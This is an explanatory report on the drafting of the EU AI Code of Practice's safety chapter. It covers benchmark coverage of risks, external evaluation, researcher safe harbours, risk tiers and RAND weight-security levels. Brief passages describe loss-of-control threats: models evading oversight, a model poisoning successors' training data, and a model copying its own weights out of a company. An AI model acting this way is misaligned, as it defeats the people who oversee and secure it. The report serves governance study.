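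On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact) and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. A question could count in more than one category. Only 31 questions in the entire collection tested offensive cyber capabilities, 17 tested knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5 tested autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

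The researchers also grouped the categories under the four risks that every signatory must assess:

| Risk | Questions | Share of all questions | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Hallucination (104,640) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | Tendency to use capabilities harmfully (1,857) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness (1,353) |
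| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment (813) |

The figure for manipulation is much too high. The researchers added up the categories without removing questions that appeared in more than one. Most of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where the judge treated a wrong answer as a hallucination, but getting a history question wrong is not an attempt to manipulate anyone. Even the small figure for loss of control makes the benchmarks look better than they are, since most of the misalignment questions test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

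The low figures also need some caution. The team left out a biosecurity benchmark from SecureBio, although they found in their own review that OpenAI and Anthropic used it, which reduced the count for weapons. The check against human experts also provides little evidence about rare categories. If the judge's counts are right, a sample of 597 questions would probably contain no cyber or weapons questions, so the experts could not tell whether the judge recognised such questions reliably.

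Companies can also test for these risks in other ways. The study covers six public benchmarks, while the Code also mentions red-teaming, simulations and uplift studies, and Paskov and colleagues had described existing software for testing how well models carry out longer tasks autonomously. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks are not enough "on their own". Their results support that conclusion, but they are not evidence that nobody tests for loss of control.

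### Why the benchmark study came too late

The study could not have reached the chairs in its published form through the last survey, because all three models that the team tried as judges came out after 30 March 2025. Its list of categories has 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, while the final chapter has 14 and 10. The missing capability is the one that could cause serious infringements of fundamental rights, which the chairs added after the third draft. The team probably worked from that draft, even though the study appeared after the final Code.

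A simpler version would have been possible much earlier. The first draft already listed cyber and weapons capabilities, autonomy, self-replication and the ability to train other models. A team that started on 14 November 2024 with an older model as the judge could plausibly have labelled a sample and submitted preliminary results by 15 January. Humanity's Last Exam was not yet available, but the other five benchmarks were. By the published counts, those five contain 29 questions on cyber offence, 17 on weapons and 5 on autonomy, and still none on self-replication or AI research.

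Those numbers would have helped answer the chairs' question about when a method fits a risk, by showing that a score on a general benchmark provides almost no evidence about loss of control. They would have changed the second draft's main rule only slightly, because the chairs had already required each evaluation to target at least one relevant risk.

The results would have been more useful for the rules on exemptions. Under the final text, a provider can avoid some duties, including outside evaluation, if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant "light-weight benchmarks". If no public benchmark measures the ability to evade oversight, equal scores on the available ones are poor evidence that this ability has not grown. The provider must also have no other reason to expect a greater risk, which makes a mistaken exemption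 less likely. Still, the chairs might have specified which benchmarks count as relevant if they had seen early figures.

Benchmark evidence has become outdated quickly since then. Prandi and colleagues found SWE-bench, a set of software tasks, among the tests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports. In February 2026 OpenAI said that a widely used version was no longer useful, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. In 2025 Prandi and colleagues described automated AI research as possibly "nascent or theoretical", and the six benchmarks in their study contain no questions about it. Such research has since become part of daily work at the leading companies.

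## When outside experts must test a model

A company that tests its own model has a financial reason not to look too hard for problems. Outside testers don't have that conflict, although they may hope that the company will hire them again. The AI Act does not settle whether a provider must use them. Recital 114 mentions both internal and independent external testing, and the chairs and the providers read it differently throughout the drafting of the Code.

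### Measure 17 and its open questions

Measure 17 of the European Commission's first draft committed providers to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or "appropriate third-party evaluators". After release, providers were to allow "meaningful" independent testing where appropriate. The outside experts might also review the provider's evidence, safeguards and safety framework. Under another measure, providers were to describe when a release would need input, or even authorisation, from outside bodies such as the AI Office.

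Words like "sufficient" and "meaningful" left nearly everything undecided, and the chairs asked participants for help:

- When is an independent assessment appropriate before release, and when is it unnecessary or counterproductive?
- Should outside experts take part repeatedly, starting before or during training?
- How should their access, time, expertise and security precautions depend on the risk, and how should the measure vary with its severity?
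- Who is an appropriate third-party evaluator, and how can the Code allow for "the current immaturity of the industry"? Could the AI Office support providers, especially small ones?
- When should providers offer research safe harbours (promises not to punish researchers who test a model in good faith) or channels for reporting vulnerabilities?

### From two triggers to a default with exceptions

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
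|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing | Only if the model may add risk or the provider lacks expertise | For every identified risk, from 2 November 2025 | For every identified risk |
| Exception for similar models | None in the measure | Similar to a model already on the EU market | As safe as a model the provider knows well, or safely derived from one | As safe as a model the provider knows well |
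| Search for an evaluator | Not covered | "Good faith effort" | For example, a public call of two weeks | For example, a public call of 20 business days |
| What the outsiders do | Testing, possibly a wider review | Relevant parts of the risk assessment | Risk assessment, including model evaluations | Model evaluations |

In the European Commission's second draft, the chairs required a provider to use outside assessors for a risk in only two situations. The first was when the provider could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market. The second was when it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for instance because a test required classified material. A large company with its own specialists could therefore have skipped the outside test for biological weapons if its new model was no better at biology than a competitor's.

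The chairs said they were responding both to participants who wanted stricter requirements than in the first draft and to others who wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary. Providers feared that the commitment would become a system of approval before release. The chairs answered that the results were due only when the model came out, and that a provider could disagree with the assessors if it recorded the disagreement in its report.

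*On the EU AI Code of Practice*, a public comment on the first draft from late November 2024, also proposed measuring added risk, judging models by their "marginal risk over the baseline" of those already available. Miles Brundage, who had recently led policy research at OpenAI, wrote it with Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, an American think tank. The comment is poor evidence of influence, because the first draft already called for less comprehensive measures where similar models had been deployed safely. Brundage and Ball did not discuss Measure 17, but they identified a weakness in any such exception. The first company to reach a new level of capability has to take precautions that later companies can skip, even though those precautions may be why the first model caused no harm.

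In the third draft, which Digital Watch reproduces, the chairs made external assessment the default for every systemic risk a provider identified. They still exempted models that were at least as safe as another model, but made this exemption harder to claim. The provider had to know enough about the other model's design and safeguards, and the chairs assumed this only for the provider's own models and fully open-source ones, so a competitor's closed model would rarely qualify. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, thought the third draft was considerably weaker than the first overall, but welcomed that it made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment.

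The final text, in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), keeps the default but narrows the task. Outside evaluators must now conduct model evaluations, whereas under the third draft they were to assess the risk as a whole. A model evaluation may show that a model can help plan a cyberattack. A risk assessment also covers who might use the model and whether the safeguards would stop them, and the final text leaves that judgement to the provider.

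The exception for similar models became broader in one respect. The third draft ruled it out if the new model had any additional capabilities, but the final text lets providers disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The comparison model must normally have passed a full risk assessment, so a company can't easily accumulate small increases over a series of exempt models. However, a model released before the Code's publication can also serve as the comparison, even if outsiders never tested it, provided the company has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Fewer new models will qualify through this loophole as they become more capable than those of mid-2025.

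A provider may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and could not appoint a qualified one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it does not have to delay the release. A public call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes about eight weeks, so a provider that starts looking when the model is finished will be tempted to say its search failed.

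### What providers objected to

Three lobbying papers give the companies' arguments in more detail than the chairs' summaries do. The papers do not name a company, but the German Bundestag's lobby register, including its *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), links two of them to Microsoft and one to Google.

In February 2025, Microsoft objected to the support that evaluators would receive. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* argues that giving them time, engineering help, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access would go far beyond existing practice, in which companies let in selected testers under strict security and confidentiality rules. Microsoft preferred a choice of methods, including bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws.

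Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* warns that mandatory third-party assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. It recommends "independent testing" instead, without explaining the difference. The paper discusses the second draft of the Code, although it entered the register on 31 March, a day after comments on the third draft closed.

Microsoft responded in April with *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. The paper argues that Recital 114 lets providers choose between internal and external testing, that few experts can assess these risks, and that nobody has established how to tell whether an external test is valid. It says mandatory external assessments would therefore use up limited safety resources without a clear benefit.

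Microsoft's suggested amendment was weaker than even the second draft, which required outside assessment if a model added risk *or* the provider lacked expertise. Microsoft wanted the Code only to encourage outside assessment, and only if the model added risk, the provider lacked expertise *and* it could find a qualified assessor. A company with its own biosecurity team would therefore never have been encouraged to seek outside assessment of biological risks, however dangerous its model.

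### How non-profits and the chairs replied

*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) was the most direct published reply. It came out on 20 March 2025, nine days after the third draft and ten days before comments closed, and compared internal testing to students writing and grading their own exams. Lisa Soder worked at the think tank Interface, and Amin Oueslati at The Future Society.

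They answered the objection about cost by arguing that an assessment costs little compared with the millions or billions that large providers spend on training, but they gave no estimate of the price. They argued that without outside assessment, the burden would fall on small European companies that build products on these models and have too little bargaining power to demand proof of safety. On confidentiality, they recommended that the AI Office accredit evaluators whom companies could trust with sensitive information.

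They replied that a mandate would help to end the shortage of evaluators, because new testing organisations need to know that they will have customers. They also pointed out that EU law already requires outside checks of syringes, boilers and the largest online platforms. The comparison with boilers is weak, because inspectors have established standards for testing them, and one of Microsoft's main points was that AI models lack such standards. The platforms are a better comparison, because the EU required annual audits of them when the profession of auditing platforms was still young.

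Soder and Oueslati wanted to exempt a provider only if a four-week search failed to produce a qualified assessor. The third draft had given a two-week call as an example, and the final text gives 20 business days, which is four weeks. This is the stronger kind of match because the figure was new and their proposal came out between the two texts. But four weeks is a common period, the chairs used the same 20 days for the length of a test, and other participants may have asked for a longer search. At most, the proposal changed the search period, since the chairs kept the exception for similar models, which Soder and Oueslati wanted to remove.

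The chairs made their own concessions in the third draft. They delayed the duty until November 2025 to give providers time to find evaluators, and let a provider reject any evaluator who would not protect its trade secrets, even if that left no one to do the work. Some technology industry bodies still called the third draft's external risk assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The final text keeps the confidentiality rule but has no separate starting date for external evaluation.

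### A survey of 76 experts

None of these arguments came with evidence that outside testing makes models safer. The closest thing was a survey dated 14 November 2024, the day the first draft came out. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked experts which measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias and discrimination. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also led the review of risk categories described earlier.

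The team began with measures from company policies, government documents and academic papers. Fifteen people rated an early list of 37 before a workshop in California on 14 June 2024, and the team used the results to produce a final list of 27. In August it approached 303 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons risks and discrimination. Seventy-six (25%) completed the survey, and another 29 started but did not finish.

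For each measure and each kind of risk, respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the measure would effectively reduce the risk. They could also answer "I don't know" or "Not feasible". They then chose the ten measures they thought would work best together, and could explain their answers in writing.

Third-party audits before deployment drew 62–87% agreement, depending on the risk, and almost two-thirds of respondents put them in their top ten. The survey described the audits as safety assessments by governments or independent auditors who could fine-tune the model for testing. Agreement was higher for incident reporting and sharing security information, at 70–91%, and was 70–86% for risk assessments before deployment. Respondents also supported having outside firms check how a company runs its own dangerous-capability tests (63–83%).

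In their written comments, experts valued auditors' independence and the chance to find risks a company had missed. They warned that evaluation methods were not standardised, that auditors needed expertise, and that an audit might miss biases or harm that develops slowly.

### What the survey can and cannot support

Uuk and colleagues surveyed opinions on whether measures would work. They did not test the effect of audits by comparing audited models with unaudited ones, which hardly anyone could have done in 2024. They also cautioned that respondents who thought a measure would work did not necessarily want it adopted, because the survey did not weigh costs.

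Providers doubted that there were enough competent evaluators to carry out audits properly, and this was their main point of dispute with their critics. The instructions excluded it by having respondents imagine that the law mandated every measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. Although 98% considered audits feasible, they were asked whether the science was mature enough, not whether there were enough auditors.

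Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, while 80% came from academia and non-profits. The team had approached about 52 people from industry, so roughly one in nine replied, compared with more than one in four of the other people approached. People who study AI risks may know more about audits than the average engineer, but they may also be more worried, and they do not have to fit an audit into a release schedule.

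The sample is also too small to rank the leading measures precisely. Even with a random sample of 76 experts, a result of 62% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The team chose whom to approach, so the true uncertainty is greater. The survey is evidence that these experts widely favoured outside audits, but not that audits work better or worse than internal risk assessments.

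### The ranking beside the drafts

The team singled out eight measures that scored well both individually and in the top-ten lists. Six of them have a close counterpart among the Code's commitments:

| Measure in the survey | Agreement | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70–91% | Serious incidents required, near-misses encouraged | Serious incidents required |
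| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% | Required | Required |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% | Required in two situations | Required by default |
| Outside check of a company's testing procedure | 63–83% | Broader outside review encouraged | No separate duty |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | Required for companies with more than 50 employees | Shorter ban on retaliation |
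| Risk-focused governance | 59–79% | Required | Required |

The other two were risk limits set by a third party (51–78%) and the filtering of inputs and outputs (51–84%). The chairs did not adopt third-party limits. In the third draft, providers instead compared their results with their own criteria. Filtering appears in the final text as an example of a safeguard.

The AI Act explains much of the overlap more simply than the survey does. It requires risk assessment and incident reporting, and it applies the EU's whistleblower law. The first draft also contained a measure on external assessment before the survey was published. The survey seems to have appeared only in December, so it was probably still not online when written comments closed two weeks after the draft.

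The timing of the changes does not suggest that the survey influenced them either. After the survey's date, the chairs first narrowed the duty to use outside experts, then widened it. The survey was public in time for comments on the second draft, so a participant could have cited it in January to support the wider duty. But the survey's measures do not include the third draft's distinctive details, such as the comparison with similar models and the two-week call. The chairs' notes on the second and third drafts of this commitment mention feedback from participants and Recital 114, but no study.

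Rishi Bommasani, the vice-chair for transparency, co-wrote the survey. According to a footnote, the work began before he was involved in the Code and is "entirely unrelated" to it. The June workshop took place before the AI Office invited anyone to take part, which supports the first claim. Another co-author, Noemi Dreksler, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, as did Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the group responsible for external assessment. Both vice-chairs could easily have known the results, but nothing shows that either used them.

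The evidence that the survey influenced the Code is therefore weak. The only evidence is that the survey was available before the third draft and that one of the chairs co-wrote it. The survey more likely gave supporters of mandatory testing a figure to quote than gave the chairs a new idea.

### Access for researchers after release

A few weeks of testing before release cannot reveal everything that millions of users will discover, so the chairs also wanted independent researchers to study models already on the market. But these researchers may break a company's terms of use and lose their accounts if they ask its model how to make a poison, even when they are only testing whether it will answer.

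Few participants objected to this part of the first draft, so in the second the chairs spelled out a safe harbour for researchers who study closed models. The proposed indicators included access within 30 days of a request and a policy that let researchers publish their findings 60 days after notifying the company. The chairs dropped the phrase "non-restrictive access" after the objections already described. They explained in the third draft that access through a programming interface was enough, and that providers could set stricter criteria for more sensitive versions of a model. In return, providers had to give free credits to researchers doing legitimate non-commercial work.

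Under the final text, a provider must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk
- the model's written reasoning, where it exists
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained to help with any request

The last of these lets researchers separate what the model can do from what its safeguards stop it from doing. The provider may not train on the researchers' tests without their permission. It publishes the selection criteria and chooses the evaluators, but the final text sets no deadline for answering an application. Unlike the third draft, it also extends the exception for similar models to this access.

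The provider must not take legal or technical action against evaluators for their testing or publications, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. For example, they may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. That is almost two weeks longer than the 30-day limit in the third draft.

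Suppose a researcher reports on 1 September that a simple prompt bypasses a model's safeguards against questions about toxins. The company can ask her to wait until about the middle of October while it fixes the problem. It may insist on a longer delay if publication would materially increase the risk, which it could often argue for a flaw of this kind. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society, responded to the final Code in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. It welcomed the external evaluations but asked for more detailed guidance and "robust safe harbor provisions" in later versions.

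### Who counts as a qualified evaluator

In the second draft, the chairs answered their question about appropriate evaluators with four criteria: expertise in the risk, technical skill where needed, information security, and independence from the provider. To show independence, assessors needed safeguards such as conflict-of-interest policies and contract terms that protected their impartiality. Alternatively, the AI Office could recognise an assessor, in which case the provider did not have to justify its choice. Assessors did not have to be based in the EU.

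The final text still calls for "independent" evaluators, but the qualifications it lists are only expertise, security and an agreement to protect confidential information. It no longer lists contractual safeguards for impartiality or recognition by the AI Office. The provider therefore selects the evaluator and judges whether it qualifies. A testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer could meet all the listed criteria, although the AI Office might dispute that it was independent.

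The AI Office returned to the question on 12 June 2026, 19 months after the first draft. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on the independence and qualifications of external evaluators, planned for 15 July. The office would choose participants for their experience in testing models or their published work on AI governance. Members of its network of evaluators, formed through the two earlier workshops, could apply with less paperwork. So many of the people best able to define a qualified evaluator would have an interest in a definition that included them.

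The AI Office wanted their opinions to help it develop "robust requirements". By then, the Code had been in use for almost a year, and enforcement was due to begin 18 days after the planned workshop.

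## Risk tiers and the security of model weights

After testers measure what a model can do, the provider has to decide whether it needs stronger safeguards. In the European Commission's first draft, the chairs wanted providers to settle this in advance by sorting dangerous capabilities into "tiers of severity". At least one tier had to represent a level of risk that would be intolerable without safeguards. The chairs asked participants what the tiers should be and whether a standard or consensus was already forming. They also asked which cybersecurity standards should protect the models and how these should differ from those in other fields.

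Companies, governments and researchers had published work on both subjects before the drafting began.

### How a tier links a test to a safeguard

A risk tier works as an if-then rule: if a model has a certain capability, the provider must have certain safeguards in place.

Suppose a company tests its models for cyberattack risk with 50 tasks, each of which requires breaking into a simulated office network. It judges that a model able to solve 30 of them without help could do much of the work of a criminal hacking group, and sets a tier at that score. Under its safety framework, the company can release such a model only once it has filters that block requests for attack code, identity checks for some users, and protection of the model's files against professional thieves. Its testers may miss some of a model's ability, so the company subtracts a safety margin of five tasks and treats the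 tier as reached at 25. If a new model solves 27 tasks, the company holds back the release until the safeguards work.

The other safeguards depend on protecting the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters or identity checks, and can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests.

### What companies had already promised

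By autumn 2024, three leading developers had published safety policies based on rules of this kind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied capabilities to "AI Safety Levels", each with its own standards for security and release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and permitted release only if a model scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, defined "critical capability levels" and matched them with protective measures.

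Governments made this practice a shared commitment at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

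The drafts show that the chairs used the Seoul commitments. The first draft's conclusion lists the commitments among the international approaches behind the text, and the chairs' tier rule uses the same unusual word, "intolerable", with a similar qualification about safeguards. The European Commission's second draft cites Outcome 3.VIII of the commitments for the duty to disclose whether governments or other outsiders have a say in release decisions. The final text keeps this duty but omits the citation.

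The commitments also made it easier to ask for tiers, since many of the companies the Code would cover had already promised something similar. Researchers influenced the tiers less directly. Their ideas about dangerous capabilities had shaped the company policies, and the chairs took the tier structure from an agreement based on those policies.

The consensus the chairs had asked about was therefore only partial. Companies agreed that they should link capabilities to safeguards, but they used different scales and set their limits separately. A "high" rating at OpenAI did not correspond to a particular safety level at Anthropic.

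### From an intolerable tier to the next tier up

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What defines a tier | Capabilities, propensities and other sources of risk | Capabilities, scenarios, expected harm or use | The same except use, plus propensities, outcomes and risk estimates | Capabilities, with other measures as an addition |
| Tier that providers must include | One that is "intolerable" without safeguards | One that is "unacceptable", for every identified risk | One that is "unacceptable", for the four required risks | One that the model has not yet reached |
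| Common scale | Open question | "Fixed and comparable" where possible | Removed | None |
| What providers must forecast | When a model will trigger risk indicators | When a model will reach each remaining tier | When a model will have the capabilities behind each remaining tier | When a model will pass the highest tier reached so far |

In November the chairs wondered whether "severity" was the right word, because the AI Act defines risk as a combination of severity and probability. In December they changed the term to "risk tiers". They also wanted providers to define the tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" where possible, and to follow any guidance from the AI Office on what level of risk was unacceptable.

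Without a common scale, two companies can reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models. One might set its tier for biological weapons to begin when a model can help a trained virologist, and the other when it can help a beginner. If both have a model that helps virologists but not beginners, only the first company has to add safeguards.

The chairs removed the common scale in the third draft, which Digital Watch reproduces. They explained that the scale "contradicted the flexibility" providers had to define tiers in different ways. They also made tiers optional for risks outside the required list, after participants said tiers did not suit all such risks.

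In the final text, Samwald and colleagues no longer require the provider to designate a tier as unacceptable. For each of the four required risks, the provider needs measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must describe how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and give a justification for why this method works.

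The new rule makes companies plan one tier ahead, but it also lets them keep adding higher tiers. A company whose model reaches its third cyber tier has to define a fourth, and the Code does not require it to say that any tier would be too dangerous. The third draft required companies to identify such a tier in advance, at least for models without adequate safeguards.

The rules on release also became stricter. The first draft let providers name conditions, such as a cost-benefit analysis, for continuing with a model they would otherwise have stopped. A provider could have argued that a model's economic value outweighed a risk above the provider's own limit. Under the final text, a provider may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or restrict the release, and then assess the model again.

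### Why the limits are capabilities and not probabilities

A company could also set a risk threshold, which states directly how much risk it will accept, such as a maximum probability of a disaster each year. A capability threshold instead describes something a model must not be able to do without stronger safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compared the two in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* in June 2024, five months before the Code's first draft. They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably.

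A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a company will accept a model only if it adds no more than 0.005 expected biological attacks a year, or one every 200 years. It estimates that 100 people a year try to carry out such an attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The model would raise that chance to 1 in 10,000:

Added risk = 100 × (1/10,000 − 1/100,000) = 0.009 attacks a year

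The model fails, but if only 10 people a year try, the added risk is 0.0009 and it passes easily. Nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack, so the decision depends on a guess. A company can find out whether its model gives correct instructions for a difficult laboratory step much more reliably than it can estimate that number.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies first define risk thresholds, then use these to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They thought risk thresholds should play a more direct role if risk estimates became more reliable.

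The final text, published in July, is closer to this advice than the third draft, published in March. Under the third draft, a provider could define a tier by its outcome alone. One of the chairs' examples was a model that sabotages the development of later models by poisoning their training data. Under the final text, every tier must describe a capability, and risk estimates can only supplement that description. The provider must still estimate the probability and severity of each risk separately.

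The resemblance is only moderate evidence of influence. The paper was available in time, and Anderljung was one of the vice-chairs. But Koessler and colleagues described capability thresholds as increasingly popular, so the chairs could have taken the approach from company policies. The Code also omits the first step in their advice, since it does not require a company to state how much risk is too much. They considered regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, but the Code leaves the decision to the provider.

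No draft contains a number for acceptable risk. Participants' responses are confidential, and the chairs' notes on the tier measures do not mention any proposal for such a number. In the third draft, the chairs asked for quantitative estimates where possible, such as a model having "an X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses". For the four required risks, providers also had to use their best efforts to track numerical indicators of how close a model was to the next tier. The final text allows estimates in numbers or in words, so a provider can report a risk as "moderate" or "critical".

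The third draft came closest to a numerical threshold in its rules on reviewing a company's safety framework. The chairs wrote that significant risks could arise during development if, for example, AI made researchers five times as productive. If other conditions were also met, the company would have had to update its review before release. The final text's measure on these reviews contains no such figure.

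### Forecasting the next tier

Some safeguards take a long time to build, so a provider that starts only when its model reaches a tier may be too late. The chairs therefore wanted providers to estimate when they would develop more dangerous models. This duty stayed in every draft, but its scope narrowed.

A company that tracks four risks, with three tiers still ahead for each, would have needed 12 forecasts under the second draft. It would also have had to identify the measurable changes it expected before a model reached each tier. The final text requires four forecasts, one for the next tier of each risk. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

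In March, the chairs limited the forecasting duty to capabilities. Participants had pointed out that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. A company can extrapolate its models' test scores from one generation to the next, but economic damage also depends on who uses the models and how others respond. The chairs also let companies pool their forecasts through industry groups, an option that remains in the final text.

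In the third draft, the chairs wanted providers to refine their forecasts over time, for example by comparing them with historical trends. The final measure on updating the framework omits this. A company that expected to reach a capability in three years and reached it in one must correct its framework, but the measure does not explicitly require it to examine why its forecast was wrong.

### RAND's five security levels

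On security, the chairs could use a scale that researchers had already finished. RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* in May 2024, almost six months before the first draft. The report describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a company should probably be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough limit of the attacker's resources |
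|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | State hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

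For each level, RAND also proposed a set of protective measures, which it called a benchmark. The chairs could therefore use the scale both to set a goal and to find measures for reaching it.

In the first draft, the chairs listed general types of protection, such as access control and screening for insider threats, and said protection should be proportional to the risk. They did not mention RAND. In the second draft, 35 days later, they required security "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark" against "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders. They encouraged providers that expected attacks by states to aim for SL4 or higher.

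The use of SL3, a security level from RAND's scale, is the clearest case of research shaping a draft of the safety chapter, because the chairs named both the level and its source. They explained that participants had asked for more concrete measures, and invited comments on whether SL3 was the right level. They did not say who had suggested RAND's scale.

### From a required level to a goal the provider sets

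In the third draft, the chairs kept SL3 as the minimum. Participants had complained that the December measures were too prescriptive, so the chairs turned those measures into examples and let each provider choose how to achieve "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". They also added AI models to the possible insider threats, since a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company.

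The list in the second draft was easier to check than the goal in the third. An inspector can see whether a company encrypts its weights, but cannot easily establish whether the company would withstand ten expert criminals for several months. A hired team can attempt a break-in, but its failure does not prove that a better team would also fail. However, the goal more easily covers new methods of attack, which a fixed list may miss.

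The third draft also made the highest levels of security more demanding, and perhaps impossible to meet. Providers that reasonably foresaw attacks by state hackers had to implement security "in line with at least the RAND SL4 security goal or equivalent". This probably included the leading AI companies, since foreign intelligence services were likely to be interested in their models. Yet in an example elsewhere in the draft, the chairs wrote that SL4 measures "do not yet exist" and that researchers were still working on them.

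In the final text, Samwald and colleagues drop the required level and instead tell each provider to define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the provider expects. The first two groups roughly paraphrase SL3 but omit "well-resourced", so a provider has more room to plan for weaker criminals. But the provider must consider how capable its models are and will become.

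RAND's report now appears only as an example of guidance. When a provider reports to the AI Office on a model, it must describe how far its security matches international standards or other guidance, "such as" this report. A provider can comply with the Code without reaching SL3 if it justifies a different goal.

The detailed measures had a different fate. An appendix to the final text lists 25 security objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it. Many of the measures come from the second draft, including:

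- a register of every device that stores the weights
- 256-bit encryption, with the keys in a special security chip
- limits on how much data can leave through software connected to the weights
- background checks on staff who could gain access to them

Providers must carry out these measures or replace them with others that achieve the same objective. The third draft had omitted a limit on the number of people with less protected access to the weights, but the chairs restored it. RAND had also recommended this limit, along with stronger interfaces and programmes against insider threats. RAND's influence is therefore greater than the single mention of its report suggests, although security experts could have proposed many of these measures independently.

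The final text is narrower in two ways. Its appendix concentrates on the weights, whereas the earlier drafts also protected unreleased research insights, which could help a thief train a similar model without stealing the original. The final text also exempts providers from the whole security commitment for any model less capable than one that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from such a model, but the exemption will cover more models as freely available ones improve.

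### Did it help to have a finished scale?

RAND's security levels entered the Code after one round of comments, while the common scale for risk tiers disappeared after one draft. Until March 2025, this seemed to show that the chairs could adopt a finished scale within weeks but had to let companies set any thresholds that had not yet been developed.

The final text does not support that explanation. Under it, providers set their own risk tiers and security goals, even though RAND had finished a security scale and nobody had produced one for the tiers. The chairs also said they dropped the common tier scale for flexibility. They did not cite a lack of ways to measure capabilities, and they required measurable tiers in both the third draft and the final text.

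The preference for flexibility explains both outcomes better. The chairs give no reason in the final text for removing SL3, but participants had already objected to prescriptive security measures in the second draft. The problem with SL4 may have added to the pressure to remove it, since a rule based on RAND's levels raised the question of what a company should do if it could not reach the level it needed.

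The finished scale still gave the chairs specific measures to copy, and these remained as the default after the required level was removed. For the tiers, the chairs had a structure from Seoul and several incompatible company policies, but no agreed set of dangerous capabilities with a safeguard for each. The AI Office can therefore check a provider's security against 25 objectives, but for the tiers it has to rely mainly on the provider's own reasoning.

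### How much the Code says about setting tiers

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. It considers the duty to set the criteria beforehand an important protection, because a company can't then relax them to suit a release. However, a provider can confirm its framework as late as two weeks before a release, and can update it if it explains the change. A company could therefore change a tier shortly before a launch, but it would have to send the AI Office the new version within five business days, which would leave a record.

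The final text also gives providers less help with setting tiers than the third draft did. In the March draft, the chairs included two partial examples, required providers to explain how each tier related to a harmful outcome, and wanted the criteria to follow best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies or expert groups. The final measure on tiers omits all of this and does not specify how many tiers a provider needs or how far apart they should be.

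*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) makes a broader criticism. It reviews more than 40 regulatory documents from several countries, including the Code, and finds "insufficient operational guidance" for carrying out risk assessments, despite detailed rules on how to structure them. This describes the tier measure well, although the paper does not study it closely. The paper also misreads a related part of the Code, defining the "trigger points" for extra tests as amounts of computing power. The Code also lets providers base them on time, stages of development or user access.

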